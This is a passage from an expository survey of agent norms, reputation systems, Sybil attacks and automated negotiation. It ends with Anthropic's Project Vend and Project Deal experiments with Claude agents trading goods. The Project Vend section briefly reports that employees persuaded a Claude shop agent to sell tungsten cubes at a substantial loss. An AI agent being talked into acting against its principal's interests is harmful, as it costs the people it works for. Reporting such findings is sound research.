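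Revision is easier if the sanction is separate from the norm. Yan and colleagues write sanctions as separate rules with their own conditions, so a regulator can waive Alice's fine in an emergency without changing the deadline. In their enforcement process, a "Controller" checks whether past sanctions worked, and a "Legislator" uses that record to update both norms and sanctions.

### Following a norm without calculating

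An agent that complies only to avoid sanctions will reconsider whenever enforcement weakens. It has internalised a norm if it follows the norm for its own sake. EMIL-I-A, an agent architecture built to model this process, keeps a score between 0 and 1 for each norm's "salience", meaning how important the norm seems to be in the group. Several cues move the score, each with its own weight:

| What the agent does or observes | Weight |
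|---|---|
| It complies with the norm itself, or breaks it | +0.99 or −0.99 |
| Neighbours comply | +0.33 |
| Neighbours break the norm and nobody punishes them | −0.66 |
| Someone punishes a violator without explanation | +0.33 |
| Someone punishes a violator and says which norm was broken | +0.99 |
| Someone states the norm | +0.99 |

An explained punishment adds three times as much to a norm's salience as an unexplained one, because bystanders learn from it that the norm exists. An unpunished violation lowers salience twice as much as an act of compliance raises it. If nobody enforces or mentions a norm, it therefore loses salience for an agent unless at least two thirds of the agent's neighbours comply, leaving aside the agent's own conduct.

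At first, an EMIL-I-A agent weighs the costs and benefits each time it decides whether to comply with a norm. Once the norm's salience reaches its maximum and the calculation produces the same result ten times in a row, the agent stops calculating and complies automatically. It still tracks salience, and drops the norm if its salience falls to zero while a competing norm has a higher score. An emergency can also override the norm.

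The designers tested groups of 50 agents in a simulated market for web services. Sharing a service kept the provider busy for a while, so a selfish agent would use other agents' services and never share its own. The two competing norms were "always share" and "share only if the quality will be high". As the designers changed the capacity of the services and the quality that users needed, EMIL-I-A agents switched from one norm to the other. The designers then mixed these agents with self-interested ones that learned from rewards, and the number of successful transactions rose in proportion to the number of EMIL-I-A agents. Some agents had to know the norms at the start, but 10 per cent of the group was enough.

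This result is weaker evidence for internalisation than it seems. The self-interested agents never punished anyone, because punishing reduced their own payoff and brought no reward, while the EMIL-I-A agents decided whether to punish without considering that loss. The improvement may have come more from their willingness to punish than from their internalised norms. A comparison with agents that punish in the same way but always calculate whether to obey a norm would separate the two effects.

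Internalisation also makes a regulator's work harder. If the ring road's regulator cuts the speeding fine because light traffic flows better without it, a driver that calculates will speed up at once. A driver that has internalised the limit will stay at 50 km/h until it concludes from its neighbours' behaviour that the norm no longer holds. The regulator would therefore have to lower the fine and also persuade this driver that the norm has changed.

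## Judging a partner from its record

A market's norms tell the camera buyer what most sellers do, but the seller it is about to pay may be an exception. The best evidence is usually how that seller has kept its earlier promises. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, built a reputation system on the Beta rule that the camera buyer already applies to ratings. Starting from Beta(1, 1), a partner that has kept r promises and broken s will keep the next one with probability

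(r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

A partner that has kept eight promises and broken two has an expected reliability of (8 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.75. Suppose the agent gains 10 if the partner honours a deal and loses 20 if it does not. The deal is worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 20 = 2.5, so the agent accepts. A stranger has no record, so its expected reliability is 0.5. The same deal with a stranger is worth −5, so the agent declines.

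The counts need not be whole numbers. A buyer whose camera arrives with a scratched case can record half a kept promise and half a broken one.

### Giving strangers a chance

If every agent reasons this way, an honest newcomer never gets the first deal from which to build a record. One remedy is for the buyer to offer a stranger trial deals at a tenth of the usual stakes, so that each gains 1 or loses 2. The buyer expects to lose 0.5 on the first trial. If the stranger keeps its promise, its expected reliability rises to 2/3, and the buyer expects to break even on a second trial. If the stranger keeps that promise too, its expected reliability rises to 3/4, and a full deal is worth 2.5. The chance of two kept promises is 1/3, so before the trials begin, the prospect of one full deal is worth about 0.83 to the buyer, more than the 0.5 it expects to lose on the trials.

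A guarantee lets the buyer deal with the stranger without a trial. If the stranger leaves a deposit of 15 that goes to the buyer when a deal fails, the buyer's possible loss falls from 20 to 5. At a reliability of 0.5, the deal is worth 2.5, as much as one with the proven partner. Any deposit above 10 makes the deal worthwhile. However, the stranger must have the money, and someone has to hold it and decide whether the deal failed.

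A seller can also use small deals to prepare a fraud. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for 135,805 dollars. Two of them had built up good ratings by making honest sales and praising each other. One defence is to weight each rating by the value of the sale. If a small sale counts for a tenth of a promise, a seller needs 20 of them instead of two to reach 0.75. That makes the fraud slower to prepare, but it also delays every honest newcomer.

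### Asking witnesses

A buyer with little experience of a seller can ask others about theirs. In *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006), an agent does this only when it lacks confidence in its own estimate of the seller's reliability. Confidence is the probability that the true reliability lies within a chosen margin of the estimate. Two kept promises and none broken give an estimate of 0.75, as do eight kept and two broken. With a margin of 0.1, confidence is 0.34 for the shorter record and 0.58 for the longer one.

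If every witness were honest and the seller treated all buyers alike, the agent could simply add the witnesses' counts to its own. TRAVOS allows for dishonest witnesses by checking each one's past reports against what happened next. Suppose a witness reports that a seller has kept eight promises and broken two:

1. The buyer sorts the report into one of five bands of reliability. A record of eight and two gives 0.75, which belongs in the band from 0.6 to 0.8.
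2. It looks up its own deals that followed earlier reports by this witness in the same band. Say there were ten, and seven went well.
3. It calculates the probability that the true success rate after such reports lies within the band. Here the answer is 0.54, which TRAVOS treats as the witness's accuracy.
4. It moves the report's mean and spread towards those of complete ignorance, keeping only 54 per cent of the difference.

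The report now counts as about 2.1 kept promises and 0.8 broken ones. If the buyer has no other evidence, its estimate is 0.64 and the deal is worth −0.9, so the buyer needs another witness or a deposit. If only two of the ten earlier deals had gone well, the witness's accuracy would be below 0.01 and the report would count for almost nothing.

Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS with 20 witnesses and 101 simulated sellers, whose reliabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1. They compared it with a version of the Beta system that ignores reports far from the average. Lying witnesses reported the opposite of what they knew, so they described a seller with a reliability of 0.9 as having 0.1. When any witnesses lied, TRAVOS was at least as accurate as the Beta system, and it improved as the buyer learned which witnesses to ignore, while the Beta system did not. When all 20 lied, both did worse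 than an agent that assumed every seller had a reliability of 0.5.

Witnesses can also mislead the buyer while it is still learning about them. When half of them lied and the buyer had only ten past interactions with each, adding their reports to its own experience made its estimates worse for a time. With twenty interactions, this did not happen. Ignoring unusual reports is a poor defence, because if no honest agent has dealt with a seller yet, the only reports about it may come from agents with a reason to lie.

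### Measuring the gap between promise and delivery

A simple count of kept and broken promises treats a camera that comes a day late much like one that never comes. The "information-based" agents that John Debenham, Carles Sierra and their colleagues developed in the 2000s keep these outcomes apart. Sierra and Debenham (2005), in *An Information-Based model for Trust*, start from P(b′ | b), the probability that the agent will observe outcome b′ when its partner has promised b. Trust is higher the closer these probabilities are to what the agent would like to see. Harbers, Verbrugge and colleagues (2008), in *The examination of an information-based approach to trust*, calculated it as

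trust = 1 − Σ P(i) × log₂ [P(i) / P*(i)],

where P(i) is the expected probability of outcome i, P*(i) is its probability under the agent's ideal, and the sum runs over all outcomes. Here is the result for three invented sellers:

| | On time | A day late | Never | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's ideal | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Seller A | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| Seller B | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
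| Seller C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.85 |

A and B are on time equally often, but B's failures are far worse, so its trust value is much lower. A weakness of the formula is that it counts any departure from the ideal, even an improvement, so Seller C scores below 1 although it is never late. A designer can reduce this effect by setting an ideal that leaves very little room for lateness.

An agent needs more than this kind of trust to decide whether to sign a contract. In Debenham and Sierra's *Agent-Based Negotiation in Uncertain Environments*, the agent combines the probability of each outcome with how acceptable it would be, and signs if the result passes a threshold. The combination can be an expected value, but it can also rule out any contract with a significant chance of disaster. For example, a deal that gains 10 with probability 0.98 and otherwise loses 400 has an expected value of 1.8, but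 a cautious agent could still refuse it. Sierra and Debenham add that an agent with little trust in its partner may demand guarantees or break off the talks.

In these models, an agent becomes less certain about a partner it no longer deals with, just as someone who stops going to a butcher gradually becomes less sure of getting the best meat there. Debenham and Lawrence (2008), in *Automating Contract Negotiation*, let each probability drift towards a background value. For example, a buyer might start with an estimate of 0.9 for a seller's reliability and a background value of 0.5. If the gap shrinks by 5 per cent each week without a deal, the estimate falls below two thirds after 18 weeks, and the buyer would then treat the seller much like a stranger.

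The agent also has to know what was delivered. Debenham and Lawrence assume an "institution agent" that always reports promptly and honestly on whether the parties kept their commitments. The same reports let the agent grade its sources of information. If a source predicts that interest rates will rise by half a point and they rise by a quarter, the agent adjusts the source's reliability according to how far the prediction misled it. They call the institution agent "conveniently simple", and assuming it exists leaves out much of the problem. In the camera market, the platform could confirm that a buyer paid and that a courier delivered a parcel, but not that the lens was free of scratches.

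Harbers and colleagues tested information-based trust in a simulated art market, where appraisers buy opinions from one another and the most accurate appraisers win more clients. In games that included a cheat, an agent that learned only from its own experience finished with an average of 22.7 clients, one that relied only on other agents' reports with 21.1, and one that used both with 24.5. The reports were useful partly because one participant always reported honestly, which an open market cannot guarantee.

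### Discarded and invented identities

Everything so far assumes that a name stays attached to the same agent. Jøsang and Ismail state this assumption, but on the internet a cheat can often drop a bad record by registering under a new name.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses the effect of free name changes in a repeated game. Randomly matched players each earn 1 a round if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. A player who cheats a cooperative partner earns 2, and the partner loses 1. If names are permanent, everyone can cooperate with newcomers and punish known cheats. But a player who can change names for free can cheat in every round, return as a newcomer and earn 2 each time.

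One way to discourage cheats from changing names is for established players to treat newcomers badly at first. A cheat has to go through this again with each new name, instead of only once like an honest player. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium achieves substantially more cooperation than this. An agent that distrusts strangers therefore protects itself against partners it knows nothing about and also reduces the incentive to change names.

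A market can charge newcomers an entry fee instead of treating them badly. If a seller can make 15 more by cheating than by delivering, a fee above 15 for each new identity removes the profit. Spread over 100 sales, a fee of 15 comes to 0.15 per sale, but someone who sells only two cameras pays 7.5 per sale and may be kept out. Friedman and Resnick therefore also proposed "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. A certificate provider gives each person one pseudonym for a given market, without revealing who they are. For software agents, the limit would have to apply to the principal, since anyone can copy a program.

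A cheat can also run many identities at once, known as Sybils, and have them praise one another. TRAVOS is vulnerable to this because, with five bands, it gives a witness with no history an accuracy of 0.2. By its formulas, four invented witnesses who each claim 1,000 kept promises raise a stranger's trust score from 0.5 to 0.675, just enough for the buyer to accept the deal it would otherwise refuse.

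Jøsang and Ismail's system can discount a rating according to the reputation of whoever gave it, so praise from an unknown identity counts for nothing. However, a good seller may still give dishonest ratings, so a cheat needs only one identity with a real record. If that identity has eight good ratings and no bad ones, it can praise a new identity for ten invented purchases, and the system will count this as 7.3 kept promises. The new identity then has an expected reliability of 0.89, and the cheat can do the same for any number of others.

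Better formulas have limits. Traupman cites a proof that Sybils can in theory exploit any system in which reputation depends only on the pattern of ratings and not on who holds which position in it. Roughly, a cheat can build a copy of the honest market out of fake identities, and the formula will give the copy the same scores as the original. One response is to measure reputation from the judging agent's own position, so that praise counts only if it comes through partners the agent has reason to trust. Another is to require some resource, such as computing time, for each account.

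Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) conjecture in *MeritRank* that a reputation system cannot be generalisable, trustless and resistant to Sybils all at once. In a trustless system, users need not rely on a central authority. The camera market already has an operator, so it can give up trustlessness more easily than a blockchain can.

### Records for language-model agents

Designers of markets for language-model agents have returned to the same problems. The most prominent system is ERC-8004, a standard for recording agents on a blockchain. According to *Tempting the Agent* (2026), it has three registries:

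- The identity registry gives each agent a token with a lasting identifier and records the blockchain address that controls it.
- The reputation registry lets clients attach public feedback to that identity.
- The validation registry holds further evidence, such as cryptographic proofs or hardware checks of how the agent runs.

*Tempting the Agent* distinguishes an agent's protocol identity from its economic identity, and notes that ERC-8004 provides only the protocol identity on the blockchain. A buyer can verify that two sales belong to the same token, but not that the same firm was behind both, or that two different tokens have different owners. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), an empirical study of agents registered under ERC-8004, says that public ledgers make feedback more transparent but that open participation makes resistance to Sybils essential. The ledger can prove that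 someone posted a rating for a camera sale, but not that the camera arrived.

Other work proposes ways to fill these gaps. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests verifiable credentials, the digital equivalent of licences and certificates. A seller's agent might carry a signed statement that it has completed 500 deliveries, and a buyer's agent could check the signature. The statement is only as reliable as its issuer, so the scheme again needs something like Debenham and Lawrence's institution agent, though regulators could revoke the credentials of bad actors. *TessIndex* (2026) criticises current systems for relying on what agents claim about their own abilities, and proposes giving agents and the tools they use a lasting identity with verified capabilities.

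*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes keeping separate reputations for different tasks, since an agent that reviews code well may write poor fiction. It also proposes letting agents stake their reputation as collateral, so that defaulting on a deal damages it. This protects a buyer less than a cash deposit does, because damage to the seller's reputation does not repay the buyer and hardly deters a seller that is about to discard its name.

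Systems for registering agents and publishing feedback are therefore more developed than the evidence that they protect anyone. The tests of TRAVOS and of information-based trust measured whether a record improved an agent's judgement, but they used simple simulated agents. A similar trial today would give some buying agents access to ERC-8004 feedback, withhold it from others, and compare how often sellers cheated each group.

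### When the model behind the name changes

Even a permanent name with honest ratings can mislead if the agent behind it has changed. A seller's principal can replace the seller's language model overnight and keep the same name, token and ratings. TRAVOS cannot account for such a change because it assumes that an agent's behaviour stays constant.

Suppose a seller has kept 50 promises, and an update then makes it break every later one. Under the basic Beta rule, its expected reliability stays above two thirds until the 25th failure, by which time the buyer has lost 500. Jøsang and Ismail's system includes a forgetting factor that shrinks the weight of all earlier ratings each time a new one arrives. With a factor of 0.9, the buyer stops after four failures and a loss of 80. But with that factor the estimate can never rise above 11/12, or 0.92, however long a partner behaves perfectly, so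 a buyer that needs 95 per cent reliability for a risky deal would never make that deal.

Harbers and colleagues tested a similar change in their art market. One appraiser behaved honestly for ten rounds, then began taking money for opinions it never sent. An information-based agent that gave all its experience equal weight finished with an average of 6.6 clients, while one that gave less weight to older experience finished with 18.8. In games where no agent changed its behavior, giving older experience less weight made no significant difference. The appraiser's switch was total, however, so it was fairly easy to detect. A model update might make a seller's descriptions less accurate without delaying its deliveries, and a single overall score could hide that for a long time.

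The buyer would do better if it knew about the update. *The Agent Economy* proposes that agents use watermarks to prove which model they run without revealing how it works. A buyer could then keep the full record while the model stays the same and count only part of it when the model changes. If it reduced the 50 kept promises to five, the seller would start again at 0.86, and the buyer would stop after three failures instead of 25. Since many sellers may run on the same model, the buyer could also treat a failure by one of them as a warning about the rest.

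## Choosing offers when the other side's preferences are unknown

The camera buyer can estimate from a seller's record whether the camera will arrive, but not how low a price the seller would accept. It has to infer that during the negotiation from a few offers and refusals.

*Tackling the Protocol Problem in Automated Negotiation* (Mohammad, 2025) describes a negotiation by its possible deals, each side's preferences over them, and what each side knows about the other's preferences. A deal sets a value for every issue, such as price, delivery date and warranty length. If price is the only issue, the prices between the two sides' reservation prices form the "zone of agreement". Neither side knows the whole zone. Yu, Ren and Zhang observe that negotiators do not want to reveal their reservation prices, deadlines or strategies, because the other side could use this information to force a worse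 deal on them.

At each turn the agent can accept, make another offer or walk away. *Bayesian learning in negotiation* (Zeng and Sycara, 1998) presents a model of this decision called Bazaar. After each message, the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. It then picks the action with the highest expected payoff over the rest of the negotiation, minus a penalty for prolonging it. The model resembles a POMDP in which the hidden state includes the other side's reservation price.

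### What an agreed protocol can guarantee

In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein separate the protocol, which fixes the kinds of deal and the order of offers, from each agent's strategy. They compare the protocol to the rules of chess and the strategy to a player's way of choosing moves. A good protocol is efficient, meaning no agent could do better without another doing worse, and stable, meaning no agent gains by departing from the recommended strategy. Stability matters especially in open systems, where newcomers may bring strategies no one has seen before.

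Suppose the camera buyer asks three sellers for sealed bids, and their reservation prices are 180, 200 and 230 euros. If the lowest bidder wins and receives its own bid, the first seller should try to guess the other bids and ask for slightly less than 200, but it may guess wrong and lose the sale. If the winner instead receives the second-lowest bid, the first seller can bid 180 and get 200 without guessing. Bidding more than 180 could not raise the price it receives, but could lose it the sale. The same reasoning applies to the other sellers, so every seller does best by bidding its true reservation price under this protocol.

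With only one seller, there is no second bid to set the price. Debenham and Simoff's *A Foundation for Informed Negotiation* cites a 1983 result by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite that bargaining between two parties is inherently inefficient. Zlotkin and Rosenschein found a similar limit when they studied agents that declare how much their goals are worth to them before negotiating. Their "strict" mechanism was more stable but less efficient than their "tolerant" one.

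Most research on automated negotiation uses alternating offers, in which one side proposes a deal and the other accepts it or makes a counteroffer. Mohammad found hundreds of strategies for this protocol but no guarantees of how well they perform. The protocol also rewards stalling, and in some evaluations more than 75 per cent of offers were repeats. Mohammad describes an alternative in which an agent that repeats an offer must keep repeating it until the negotiation ends, and a deal requires both sides to have proposed and accepted it. For many negotiations with a finite list of deals, this protocol has an equilibrium strategy that reaches an efficient agreement even if neither side knows the other's preferences. Mohammad thinks it highly unlikely that any one protocol could do this for every negotiation.

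### Learning from an opening price

Under alternating offers, an agent's results depend heavily on how well it estimates the other side's preferences. Suppose a buyer values an item at 90 and can make one final offer. The seller's reservation price is either 60 or 80, and the buyer thinks both are equally likely. An offer of 60 is accepted half the time, for an expected gain of 0.5 × 30 = 15. An offer of 80 is always accepted but gains only 10, so the buyer should offer 60.

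Before the buyer makes its offer, the seller asks for 100. The buyer treats this opening as three times as likely from a seller whose reservation price is 80 as from one whose reservation price is 60, so it raises the probability of 80 from 0.5 to 0.75. Offering 60 is now worth 0.25 × 30 = 7.5, and 80 becomes the better offer. The two offers are worth the same when the probability of 80 is two thirds.

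In Zeng and Sycara's example, a supplier's reservation price is either 90 or 100 dollars, and suppliers in the trade usually ask for 17 per cent more than their reservation price. When the supplier asks for 117, the probability the buyer assigns to a reservation price of 100 rises from 50 to 85.7 per cent. The buyer simply offers its average estimate of the reservation price, so its offer goes up from 95 to 98.57. This rule works poorly here, because a supplier that needs 100 will refuse 98.57 and one that needs 90 would have accepted less.

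They also simulated 500 bargains over a price between 0 and 100. Agents that did not learn conceded a fixed percentage at each turn, while learning agents used their estimate of the other side's reservation price. Joint utility is the product of the two sides' shares of the zone of agreement, so an even split scores the maximum of 0.25.

| Who learns | Joint utility | Offers exchanged |
|---|---|---|
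| Both | 0.22 | 24 |
| Neither | 0.18 | 34 |
| Only the buyer | 0.15 | 28 |

The buyer did better when only it learned than when both sides did, but at the supplier's expense. A single bargain that split the zone 82 to 18 would score about 0.15. Learning therefore helped the pair only when both sides could learn.

### When the seller bluffs

A seller that knows how the buyer reasons can exploit that reasoning. If its reservation price is 60, it gains nothing from selling at 60 and 20 from selling at 80, so it should also open at 100. This works while few such sellers do it. The buyer should go up to 80 only if an opening of 100 is more than twice as likely from a seller that needs 80 as from one that would accept 60. Once bluffing is common enough to push the ratio below two, the buyer goes back to offering 60. Sellers that really need 80 then make no sale, although any price between 80 and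 90 would have suited both sides.

A buyer with nested beliefs can predict the bluff and give less weight to the opening price. This stops it from overpaying, but the buyer still cannot tell the two kinds of seller apart. Zeng and Sycara prove that a Bayesian learner does at least as well in the long run as an agent that does not learn, provided it never rules out what the other side actually does. They acknowledge that real negotiations rarely meet this condition and may end before the learner's beliefs become accurate.

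### Learning which issues matter

When a deal covers several issues, both sides can gain if each gives way on what matters less to it. Hindriks and Tykhonov (2008), in *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning*, infer the opponent's priorities from its bids. They assume that a bid b is worth

u(b) = w₁e₁(x₁) + w₂e₂(x₂) + … + wₙeₙ(xₙ)

to the opponent, where xᵢ is the value of issue i, eᵢ scores that value from 0 to 1, and the weights w sum to 1. The hypotheses cover every ranking of the issues and a set of simple scoring functions, which rise, fall or peak somewhere in the middle.

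The agent cannot see what a bid is worth to the opponent. It therefore assumes that the opponent opens with its favourite deal and gives up about 0.05 of utility with each new bid. Hypotheses that fit this pattern gain probability:

P(b | h) ∝ exp(−(u(b | h) − u′)² / 2σ²),

where u(b | h) is the bid's utility under hypothesis h, u′ is the predicted utility, and σ sets how far the opponent may stray from the pattern.

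Suppose a seller negotiates over price and delivery time. It lowers the price twice, reducing its price score by 0.15 each time, and never changes the delivery time. If price has a weight of 1/3, the seller's utility falls from 1 to 0.95 and then 0.90, exactly as predicted. If price has a weight of 2/3, it falls to 0.90 and then 0.80. With σ at 0.05, the buyer's belief that the seller cares more about delivery time rises from 0.5 to 0.62 after the first cut and 0.92 after the second. The buyer can now accept slow delivery in return for a lower price. But a seller that cares mainly about price and concedes twice as fast would make the same bids, and the buyer would wrongly infer that it cares more about delivery time.

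Hindriks and Tykhonov's learning agent compares bids that are equally good for itself and sends the one it estimates is best for the opponent. It concedes only when it can't find a bid that is better for the opponent and equally good for itself. In a test with four issues and 810,000 possible deals, the learning agent reached a utility of 0.83 and its opponent 0.76. An agent that considered only its own preferences reached 0.64 and its opponent 0.56. A third strategy, which used public knowledge about which deals are similar, came close to the learning agent's result, reaching 0.78 for itself and 0.77 for its opponent.

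With ten scoring functions per issue, the number of hypotheses grows from 12 million for five issues to about 4 × 10¹⁶ for ten. A faster version learns each weight and each scoring function separately, which would reduce the ten-issue case to about 200 hypotheses. In a ten-issue test, it performed similarly to the strategy based on public knowledge.

### Assuming as little as possible

Debenham and Simoff avoid assumptions about how the opponent decides. Their agent uses the offers and refusals it has received, plus a few basic preferences, such as that a seller would rather have more money. Among the probability distributions that fit this information, it chooses the one with maximum entropy, a measure of uncertainty defined as −Σ p log p. The agent therefore treats possibilities as equally likely when the evidence does not favour one over another.

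Take the buyer that values an item at 90. The seller has refused 40 and asked for 100, so the buyer treats every reservation price in between as equally likely. An offer of x is worth

(90 − x) × (x − 40) / 60,

which is highest at x = 65, halfway between the refused offer and the buyer's own value. If the seller had asked for 120, the best offer would still be 65. An inflated opening price therefore has no effect on this buyer, but a refusal does. If the seller refuses 65, the same calculation gives a next offer of 77.5. A seller that would have accepted 60 can gain 12.5 by refusing once, as long as the buyer comes back.

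The method can also handle offers that cover several issues, such as price and warranty. In Debenham and Simoff's example, the agent is selling an item with up to four years of warranty. The buyer has refused to pay $14 with two years of warranty and has offered $13 with three. The agent estimates a probability of 0.27 that the buyer would pay $18 with four years. It values that package at $14.50, so the offer has an expected gain of $0.95, the highest of any available offer. The method avoids false assumptions by assuming little, but it also leaves out knowledge that could improve the estimate, such as how much buyers usually pay for a longer warranty.

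### Bargaining repeatedly with the same partner

A firm that buys from the same supplier every week can learn from earlier bargains. *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game* (Guy, Homolová and Gaj, 2022) studies an abstract version of this situation. In each of 60 rounds, two players each demand part of 10 Czech crowns without seeing the other's demand. If the demands add up to 10 or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise both get nothing.

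Guy and colleagues treat the game as an MDP from one player's point of view. The state is the pair of demands from the previous round, the action is the next demand, and the transition probabilities come from a model of the opponent. A learning player estimates these probabilities by counting how the opponent has responded to each pair of demands. It uses a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. If a and b are the two demands, the player's reward is

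R = (1 − ω) × money received − ω × |10 − a − b|.

The weight ω, between 0 and 1, measures how much the player cares about using the whole sum. With ω at 0.5, a player that demands 6 gets a reward of 3 if the other demands 4, 2.5 if the other demands 3 and leaves one crown unclaimed, and −0.5 if the other demands 5.

The table gives averages over different values of ω. The "fixed rules" are based on experiments with people and generally adjust the demand after each round to use up the sum.

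| Players | Rounds with a deal | Joint winnings, out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| One optimises without learning, one follows fixed rules | 51.5% | 272 |
| One optimises and learns, one follows fixed rules | 66.4% | 365 |
| Both optimise, neither learns | 76.6% | 438 |
| Both optimise and learn | 92.2% | 535 |
| Both optimise and learn, after 30 practice rounds | 97.5% | 565 |

In the first pairing, the optimising player earned less than its opponent (131 crowns against 142), probably because it adapted to a player that followed fixed rules. The best results came when two agents of the same design played each other. Both players also knew the size of the sum, whereas the camera buyer does not know the size of the zone of agreement.

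### Bargaining with people

People often refuse deals that would leave them better off, so an agent that models only their material gains will mispredict them. Gal, Grosz and colleagues (2010), in *Agent Decision-Making in Open Mixed Networks*, built agents that learn how people respond to offers. They used Colored Trails, a board game in which players need chips of certain colours to reach a goal and can trade chips to get them. In the simplest version, one player proposes a trade and the other accepts or refuses. The agent describes each possible offer by four social factors:

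- Individual benefit is the responder's gain.
- Aggregate benefit is the two players' combined gain.
- Advantage of outcome is how far ahead of the proposer the responder would finish.
- Advantage of trade is how much more the responder would gain than the proposer.

The agent multiplies each factor by a weight, adds the results to get u, and estimates the probability of acceptance as 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ). It learned the weights from 192 games between people. The version that Gal and colleagues tested had two types of responder, and both types gave the most weight to aggregate benefit.

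In the test, ten people responded to offers from this agent, from one another and from two agents based on game theory. The Nash equilibrium agent proposed the best deal for itself that still gave the responder some gain. The Nash bargaining agent proposed the deal that maximised the product of its own gain and the responder's.

| Proposer | Total points | Accepted | Refused | No offer made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
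| Learning agent | 2,880 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| People | 2,440 | 16 | 1 | 4 |
| Nash bargaining agent | 2,400 | 14 | 2 | 5 |
| Nash equilibrium agent | 2,100 | 13 | 8 | 0 |

In one game, the responder would have had 150 points without a deal. It refused an offer from the equilibrium agent of 160 points for itself and 180 for the proposer, but accepted 170 each from the learning agent. The learning agent also asked for favours. One responder agreed to drop from 170 points to 150 so that the agent could rise from 45 to 70. But with only 21 games per proposer, the evidence that the learning agent outscored people is weak.

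People's generosity also depended on how the choice was presented. In a separate experiment, proposers offered responders an average gain of 47.6 points in Colored Trails, but only 36 when the same deals appeared as a table of payoffs. Weights learned on one trading site may therefore be wrong for another.

Gal and colleagues designed a second agent, PURB, for repeated games in which players could break their promises. PURB tracks how often a partner proposes to give more chips than it requests, which measures helpfulness, and what share of promised chips the partner delivers, which measures reliability. It sends reliable partners all the chips it promised them and usually sends unreliable partners nothing. PURB averaged 143 points against people, not significantly more than the 136 that people averaged against one another. When both players needed chips from each other, PURB scored significantly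 higher than people did, with 163 points compared to 131.

PURB was also more reliable than people, and it scored higher in games where it was more reliable. Those higher scores may have come from having better partners rather than from keeping promises, since PURB keeps more promises with reliable partners, who are better to trade with anyway. In another 5,040 games between programs, some written by students, a variant that adjusted its cooperativeness to each partner outscored all the others. The cooperative programs it played against averaged 114.8 points, compared with 98.2 for the uncooperative ones.

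### Honesty and fairness when lying pays

A seller that would accept 60 is lying if it says "I cannot go below 80", but not if it just opens at 100. If every seller obeyed a norm against such lies, the buyer in the earlier example could offer each seller its reservation price. Every worthwhile deal would go through, and the average gain per meeting would rise from 15 to 20. But the buyer would get all of that gain, so a seller that would accept 60 could gain 20 by claiming that its minimum was 80.

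A seller gives up less by being honest under a norm of splitting the gain evenly. If the buyer states its value of 90 and the seller admits to 60, they trade at 75 and the seller gains 15. If the seller claims 80, they trade at 85 and it gains 25. Lying therefore earns the seller an extra 10, compared with 20 without the norm. If the probability of detection is 0.1, a sanction that costs the seller just over 100 would deter the lie, rather than just over 200. The buyer has to be honest too, since it could lower the price from 75 to 71 by claiming a value of 82.

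The two norms differ in how easily others can enforce them. Responders in Colored Trails could see both players' scores, and they punished unfair offers by refusing them. A camera buyer cannot tell whether a price is fair without knowing the seller's reservation price, so a lie about that price can make an unfair deal look fair. Such a lie usually leaves no evidence, though the seller might give itself away by selling an identical camera for 65 the next day. An honesty norm is easier to enforce against broken promises and hidden faults, because the buyer can check what arrives.

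## What happened when AI agents traded for people

Most agents in earlier bargaining experiments haggled over points, chips or invented goods. Since 2025, language models have also traded real belongings on people's behalf. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began with an agent on only one side of each trade. In Project Vend, a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office. Anthropic reports that the model lost money over time and that employees persuaded it to sell them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

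The next experiment, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), put agents on both sides of every deal. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Their answers became the agent's instructions. Each agent had $100 to spend. For a week the agents posted listings, made offers and closed deals in a chat channel without consulting anyone. Afterwards people brought in the goods and exchanged them.

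The agents had more than 500 items to sell and closed 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars. Participants rated the deals as fair, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service. Half of the deals were for 12 dollars or less, and few people would spend long haggling over so little. This fits the view of the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, who expect agents to make trading much cheaper. The agents also made mistakes that a single question would have prevented, such as when one bought its principal the same snowboard he already owned.

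### Better models got better prices

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel and did not tell participants until the end how the runs differed or which one was real. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The people, goods and instructions were the same in each run, so Anthropic could compare the models directly.

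Opus users completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. When Anthropic compared prices for items that sold in more than one run, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. If the two effects add together, an item costs about $5 more when Opus sells it to Haiku than when Haiku sells it to Opus, or about a quarter of the average price of $20.05. One buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku sold it and $65 for the same bike when Opus did.

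The people with the weaker model did not seem to notice. Participants rated the average Haiku deal 4.06 and the average Opus deal 4.05, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both parties. Of the 28 participants who had each model once in the mixed runs, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in three. The sample is too small to show that people cannot tell the difference, and a couple of dollars per deal is easy to overlook. But if people do not notice that they are getting worse deals, they have no reason to complain or switch to another agent.

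Instructions seemed to matter much less. Some participants told their agents to negotiate hard and open with very low offers, while others wanted to seem nice to their colleagues. The aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices, aggression had no significant effect on sellers' prices, and it did not help buyers either. This evidence is weaker than the evidence about models, because Anthropic assigned the models at random but let participants choose their own instructions.

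### A market for books

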